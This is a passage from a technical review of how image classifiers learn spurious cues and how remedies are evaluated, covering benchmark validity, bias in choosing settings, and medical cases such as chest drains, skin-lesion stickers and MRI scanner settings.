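| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG met none of the requirements. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a check, with no useful spurious cue. It and MultiNLI, a text benchmark, met the first two requirements but not the third. NICO++ had a *K* of −0.47, so its difficulty seems to come mainly from something other than a spurious correlation. That would explain why methods rank so differently on it than on Waterbirds.

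A spread across methods of 3.0 points was enough to pass and 2.2 was not, but Bell and colleagues don't justify a cutoff between the two. Waterbirds and Citybirds may also have high agreement scores partly because Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the same program as Waterbirds, changing only the backgrounds.

The ImageNetBG result is also not evidence against the background swaps of Xiao and colleagues, because ImageNetBG uses the original images from their ImageNet-9 collection, without swapped backgrounds. It also has no background labels, so its groups are the classes.

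Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating the dataset's *K* and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. They compared this with choosing the method that had the best average over all benchmarks, or over the valid ones only. Matching by *K* gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. But on MetaShift, the method chosen by *K* scored 72.3%, while the one with the best average over valid benchmarks scored 80.0%. Matching by *K* is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the chosen method still needs to be tested on the new data.

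Bell and colleagues also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, whatever its statistical merits, because its binary gender labels could reinforce harmful views.

### Test sets that hide the harm

Many test sets contain new kinds of data but are not designed specifically to test for spurious patterns. On these test sets, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on the new data too, a trend known as accuracy on the line. Models trained in the ordinary way often score highest. One could conclude that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

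Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the test sets are at fault. Relying on a cue does harm only if the cue's relation to the label changes enough between training and testing, and in many popular benchmarks it does not. In the racket example, a new collection in which 10% of rackets appear without people would differ from COCO, but the original classifier would still find more rackets (82.1%) than the repaired one (79.0%).

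A harmful change can also affect only part of a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe OODSelect, a method that searches a test set for images on which the usual trend does not hold. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks. Such a search could find some exceptions by chance, but they report that the images within a subset were related in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

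Researchers with object annotations can look for this more directly, because they can sort the images by a named object before they see any results. OODSelect is more useful when nobody knows which objects to sort by.

Some researchers also build test sets in which the change is certain to matter. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) includes a digit-recognition task where writing style is the spurious cue, and reports results with the training correlation intact, removed and reversed. The remedies had the largest advantage over ordinary training when the correlation was reversed, with gains of 3% to about 10%. A reversed test is not enough on its own, however, because a classifier that had learned to use the cue in the opposite direction would also do well on it.

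### Choosing settings without inflating the result

Most remedies have settings to choose, such as the weight of a penalty or the number of edited images. If someone tries several settings and reports the one with the best test score, some of the apparent gain will be luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of nine points, as they might on a split of 30 images. The highest score will on average be about 14 points above the true accuracy. Testing every setting on the same images makes their errors more alike, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

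Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings. They compared methods meant to work on new kinds of data under the same conditions and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the others across seven datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study to inconsistent evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points to pretrained weights as a remaining problem, since a network may have learned about the test conditions before the experiment begins.

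Results can be too optimistic even when settings are chosen on separate validation images, if those images contain more exceptions to the correlation than a user would have. Li and colleagues decided when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on a validation set in which all combinations of class and cues were equally common, so even methods that trained without cue labels benefited from those labels. Bell and colleagues also chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy. The methods may perform much worse when no group labels are available for choosing settings.

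The choice of validation labels can determine which pattern a method repairs. Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. On UrbanCars, the first network relied mostly on backgrounds after one pass through the data, and about equally on backgrounds and objects after two. With one pass, the second network's accuracy dropped by 8.1 points for unusual backgrounds and 13.3 for unusual objects. With two, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3. Someone choosing the number of passes would therefore pick one if they had only background labels and two if they had only object labels.

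In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) instead kept the strong correlation in their validation data, as a user with one biased dataset would have to. They concluded that this left too few images from the rare groups to choose settings reliably. For example, 1,000 validation images with UrbanCars's training mix would include only two or three cars for which both cues are unusual. They found CFKD the most consistently effective method, but Bender helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

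In their full COCO experiment, Plumb and colleagues chose settings by training on half of the training images and measuring balanced average precision on the other half. This gave them more images in the rare splits without touching the test set. The procedure produced a poor setting for feature splitting, so they used that method's published default instead. The exception probably helped the rival method, but it shows that a sensible selection rule can fail.

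### A short evaluation protocol

Someone who wants to know whether a remedy has worked could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which mixes of images the classifier is likely to meet, and include the original mix and the balanced distribution.
2. Before training, set aside natural test images for every split. Search for more images of the rare combinations, and check by hand that they are in the right split.
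3. Choose settings on different images, try as many settings for ordinary training as for the remedy, and state which labels the choice required.
4. Test the original and repaired classifiers on the same images. Report accuracy on each split with its uncertainty, and only then calculate the gaps and the accuracy on each mix.
5. Remove and add both Main and Spurious, using a kind of edit that was not part of training.
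6. Measure reliance on other known cues, such as the background, before and after the repair.
7. Repeat the training several times, and test on a second dataset that poses a similar problem.

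## Do the methods hold up on medical images?

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease, much as the racket classifier learned to detect people. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier whose "expert-level" performance dropped to that of a first-year resident on X-rays without drains. Mistakes on those X-rays are serious because patients without a drain may not have been treated yet.

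Spurious correlations are harder to repair in medical images than in photographs. The disease may fill only a small part of the image, and outlining it takes a specialist rather than a crowd worker. Saab and colleagues estimate the cost from the number of clicks: one for an image label, two for a box and about 45 for a mask. For 10,000 images with one abnormality each, at one second per click and $100 an hour, boxes would add about $280 to the cost of image labels, and masks about $12,200.

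The cues are also different. *Beyond Classification* (2026) lists scanner artifacts, acquisition protocols and image borders among the cues that medical classifiers may exploit. Annotators can't outline a scanner setting the way they can outline a drain.

### Stickers beside skin lesions

Plumb and colleagues tested SPIRE on photographs of skin lesions, which a classifier had to label malignant or benign. Brightly coloured stickers appear beside many of the benign lesions, and the classifier relied on them. The dataset has no sticker masks, so the researchers made their own:

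1. A segmentation program divides each photograph into small regions and records the average colour of each.
2. A clustering program sorts the regions into nine groups by colour.
3. A person looks at a few examples from each group and decides whether the group represents stickers.
4. A simple classifier assigns each region of a photograph to one of the nine groups.

The resulting masks had 86.7% recall and 99.0% precision, so they missed some stickers but rarely marked anything else. The method suits stickers because they differ in colour from skin, so it would probably miss a grey tube on a grey X-ray.

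The table shows averages over eight trials. The figures in brackets are standard deviations of the change from the ordinary classifier.

| Method | Average precision, original mix | Average precision, balanced | Change in average recall gap | Change in average hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 78.3% | 71.0% | – | – |
| SPIRE | 78.8% (4.9) | 76.4% (2.4) | −20.5% | −39.0% |
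| Feature splitting | 70.7% (6.8) | 68.0% (3.8) | −31.3% | −61.0% |

SPIRE's gain of 5.4 points in balanced average precision on the lesion dataset is about five times its average gain on COCO. However, the lesion dataset has too few malignant lesions with stickers to measure accuracy on them, so Plumb and colleagues used edited images for this part of the test. They acknowledge that this may have affected balanced average precision and the recall gap.

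"Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations" argues that SPIRE still improved the classifier, because average precision on the original mix rose by 0.5 points and the hallucination gap shrank. The rise is weak evidence because it is far smaller than its standard deviation. The smaller gap is better evidence, but feature splitting shrank it more while making the classifier less accurate. The experiment is therefore encouraging but less conclusive than the one on runways and streets.

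### Training on the location of the disease

Saab and colleagues used masks of the disease instead of masks of the spurious cue. They trained networks on 10,096 chest X-rays with image labels, boxes or masks, and tested them on 1,000 others. With boxes or masks, the network learns to mark the diseased pixels, not just label the whole image.

They calculated AUC (where 50 is chance) for all test images and for the subset that breaks the correlation, which shows a pneumothorax or a drain but not both. A classifier that used only the drain would score 0 on this subset.

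They also trained networks to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, on images selected to strengthen correlations between the diagnosis and seven cues, such as hair, rulers and dark corners. The test images reverse these correlations. GEORGE, one of the methods they compared, groups similar images and treats the groups as if they had different spurious features.

| Training | X-rays, all | X-rays that break the correlation | Skin lesions |
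|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 90.9 | 45.5 | 35.9 |
| Image labels, Just Train Twice | 92.6 | 55.9 | 44.4 |
| Image labels, GEORGE | 92.0 | 63.4 | 51.4 |
| Boxes | 92.4 | 72.0 | 30.5 |
| Masks | 93.3 | 82.0 | 72.7 |

Across all X-rays, the five scores are within 2.4 points of each other, so an ordinary test would show little difference between the methods. On the X-rays that break the correlation, the scores differ by up to 36.5 points.

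Masks probably help because they separate the drain from the disease. An image label in effect marks every pixel of the X-ray as diseased, including the drain, whereas a mask leaves out most of the drain. Saab and colleagues prove that, once the marked region is precise enough, making it more precise reduces how much information a cue like the drain gives about which marked pixels are diseased. With a perfect mask, the cue gives no such information by definition, since every marked pixel is diseased. The proof assumes that the cue and the disease never overlap.

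The networks trained on boxes and masks had a different architecture from the one trained on image labels, which may explain part of their advantage. But the box and mask networks were trained with the same procedure, so the differences between them, 10 points on X-rays and 42 on skin lesions, are better evidence that precise annotations matter.

Bounding boxes did not help on skin lesions. They covered about 50% more of the image than the masks, and Saab and colleagues suspect that the boxes included too many spurious cues. Even with masks, the networks relied most on cues that overlap the lesion, such as hair, and least on dark corners, which rarely touch it.

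Overlap may also explain why the score for X-rays that break the correlation remained 11 points below the overall score. The tip of a drain often lies inside the pneumothorax, so the drain's position is a clue to where the pneumothorax is. Saab and colleagues add that patients with drains may have larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

The method does not need a mask for every image. With only 300 masks of diseased lungs, the score on the X-rays that break the correlation was still 20 points higher than with image labels alone. When masks were scarce, training on additional images without masks added about five points.

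### When the surroundings contain medical evidence

Masks can also be too narrow. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (Parmar et al., 2022) found that, on medical images, methods that make a classifier focus only on the abnormal region did no better than ordinary training. Parts of the image outside the abnormality contained useful evidence. Wider masks that covered all the relevant regions improved these methods on new kinds of data, but the methods beat ordinary training only when the researchers also used more training images.

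This doesn't necessarily contradict Saab and colleagues' results. Their networks were trained to mark the disease but could use the whole X-ray to find it, whereas a penalty on everything outside the mask discourages a network from using the surroundings.

### Several findings in one X-ray

A chest X-ray may show several abnormalities, or findings, in different places. A method that combined all their bounding boxes into one mask could reward a classifier for using one finding to detect another.

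Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, therefore make a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding and compare it only with that finding's own boxes. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, discard values below 0.5 and calculate

penalty = 1 − (sum of the remaining map inside the finding's boxes ÷ sum of the whole remaining map)

If the remaining values add up to 10 and those inside the boxes add up to 7, the penalty is 0.3. The method averages the penalties for each finding, then averages across findings, so common findings don't dominate. It adds the result to the ordinary loss.

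The map does not have to fill the box, because a box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. A classifier trained to highlight the whole box would learn to treat healthy tissue as evidence of disease. CAMAL, by contrast, rewards a map that covers the whole object, which makes more sense with an exact mask than with a box.

Faruqui and Dubey tested the method on 15,000 X-rays with boxes for 14 findings. The table compares ordinary training with the strongest penalty they tried.

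| Network | Share of map inside boxes: ordinary | Share of map inside boxes: with penalty | Mean average precision: ordinary | Mean average precision: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% | 55.1% | 50.6% | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Swin-B | 9.5% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 66.6% |

The maps moved towards the right boxes in every network, and even a penalty one tenth as strong produced most of this change. Mean average precision rose for three of the four networks. But Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

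They also used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the improvement, and they acknowledge that better maps do not prove that a network relies on the right evidence. All the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Testing on X-rays that break a known correlation, as Saab and colleagues did, would show more directly whether the method reduces reliance on spurious cues.

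### Hiding the lungs

A removal test can check for reliance on unknown cues by hiding the region that doctors need for a diagnosis. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays and lung masks drawn by a segmentation model. They trained networks to detect five conditions, using five versions of the images:

- the full X-ray
- the X-ray with the lungs blanked out along their outline
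- the X-ray with a box around the lungs blanked out
- only the lungs
- only the box around the lungs

They then tested each network on all five versions. Networks trained and tested on images with the boxed lung area removed still had an AUC of at least 74 for every condition, with pneumonia the lowest. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 60 for pneumonia. The area outside the lungs therefore contains more information about the diagnosis than these three facts.

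Networks trained on full X-rays also used this information. For all five conditions, they did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs, where their scores for three conditions were close to or below chance.

Some of the evidence outside the lungs is legitimate. An enlarged heart lies partly outside the lung masks, and fluid around a lung may too. When Sourget and colleagues gradually widened the visible border around the lungs, performance approached that on full images only once the border was wide. Images with blanked-out areas also differ from the full X-rays the network was trained on, which may explain part of its poor performance on the lungs alone. To find out whether a diagnosis was still possible, the researchers asked a radiology resident to read 75 full and masked images, but three images for each combination of condition and masking are too few to estimate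 the resident's accuracy precisely.

The same test gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. With the disc and the box around it hidden, the AUC was 44, close to the 50 expected by chance. The AUC was 68 for full images and 78 for the disc alone. Removing the surroundings therefore seems to have helped, but the dataset has only 1,345 images, and scores on small test sets are uncertain.

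### Removing the disease but keeping the drain

One can test whether a classifier relies on drains by removing the pneumothorax from an X-ray and leaving the drain in place. A classifier that still predicts a pneumothorax is probably responding to the drain.

An image generator may have trouble making this edit because it learns from the same kind of data as the classifier. Asked to remove a pneumothorax, it may remove the drain too. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, solve this with two masks. The edit mask covers the pneumothorax, and the keep mask covers the drain. The generator works in many small steps, and at each step the method does the following:

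1. It applies the written instruction, such as a request for healthy lungs, only inside the edit mask.
2. It lets the generator adjust the rest of the image without an instruction, so that the edit has no sharp border.
3. It restores the original content inside the keep mask.

With a single mask, the method would have to either keep everything outside it unchanged, which can leave visible edges, or let the drain change. Pérez-García and colleagues found that a classifier that had learned to detect drains gave false alarms when they removed the pneumothorax. They also removed signs of COVID-19 from X-rays while keeping the marks that identified the hospital. A classifier whose positive and negative training cases came from different hospitals still reported the disease.

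RadEdit assumes that the cue and the disease mostly do not overlap in the image, which is only roughly true of chest drains and pneumothorax. It also needs masks of both. If the edit leaves part of the pneumothorax behind, an apparent false positive may be a correct diagnosis, so a radiologist should check the edited images.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a way to look for drains without masks or drain labels. The method breaks a network's internal representation into 12,288 features, selects the 120 that best separate X-rays with and without a pneumothorax, and uses a language model to score how likely each is to be spurious. In one version, the language model looks for tubes and drains. In another, it looks for any cue that is not evidence of the disease, which could also reveal cues that nobody suspected.

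### Cues that a mask cannot separate

In some medical images, the spurious cue is a property of the whole image. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, studied microscope images too large for a network to process at once. They cut each image into patches and labelled a patch "tumour" if it contained at least one tumour pixel. Patches with tumours usually contained a lot of tissue, while patches without tumours were mostly background. The classifier made more mistakes on tumour patches with little tumour and on healthy patches with a lot of tissue.

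One cannot remove this cue by cutting out the tissue, because the tumour is part of it. The masks are still useful for measuring how much tissue each patch contains. Asaad and colleagues used a cutoff to divide patches into those with little and much tissue, which gave four groups. They then trained the network with GERNE, a method that compares two batches of images at each step, one with the usual correlation and one with a weaker correlation:

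update direction = *g*₂ + β × (*g*₂ − *g*₁)

Here *g*₁ is the gradient of the loss on the usual batch, *g*₂ is the gradient on the less biased batch, and β sets how far to go beyond *g*₂ in the direction that weakens the correlation.

| Cutoff for tissue | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy over the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the patch | Ordinary | 73.5% | 92.3% |
| 10% of the patch | GERNE | 80.9% | 90.9% |
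| 3% of the patch | Ordinary | 69.5% | 92.9% |
| 3% of the patch | GERNE | 76.4% | 88.6% |

GERNE raised worst-group accuracy by about seven points at both cutoffs. Choosing the ordinary network by its worst-group rather than average accuracy on the validation images had already raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points at one cutoff and 21 at the other. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the cue, since a patch with little tissue can contain only a little tumour, which is hard to recognise.

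Scanner settings are even harder to locate. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell breast MRI slices with a tumour from slices without one, using scans from more than 900 cancer patients. They built training and validation sets in which a chosen cue matched the label perfectly. For example, all tumour slices might come from scanners with one magnetic field strength and all other slices from scanners with another. They then tested the networks on randomly selected patients. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, in that order.

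| Cue | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75%, 76% | 77%, 81% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
| Menopause | 85%, 71% | 71%, 69% |
| Type of surgery | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |

The networks trained with field strength or orientation as the cue did almost perfectly on the validation images but little better than chance on the test images. Won and colleagues repeated these two experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results. The other cues had much weaker effects. Some of the drop for ethnicity may be due to its smaller training set, which had 4,974 images compared with 19,252 for the networks trained without a cue.

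Won and colleagues report that people cannot tell the two field strengths apart by eye, so nobody could mark the difference in an image or notice it in an attribution map. However, the dataset records each scan's field strength, which is enough to group the images without masks. Group DRO and DFR could use these groups if some training images broke the correlation, but none do in these training sets. Flipping training images at random, whatever their label, would remove orientation as a cue. For field strength, the safest remedy is to collect scans with and without tumours from both kinds of scanner.
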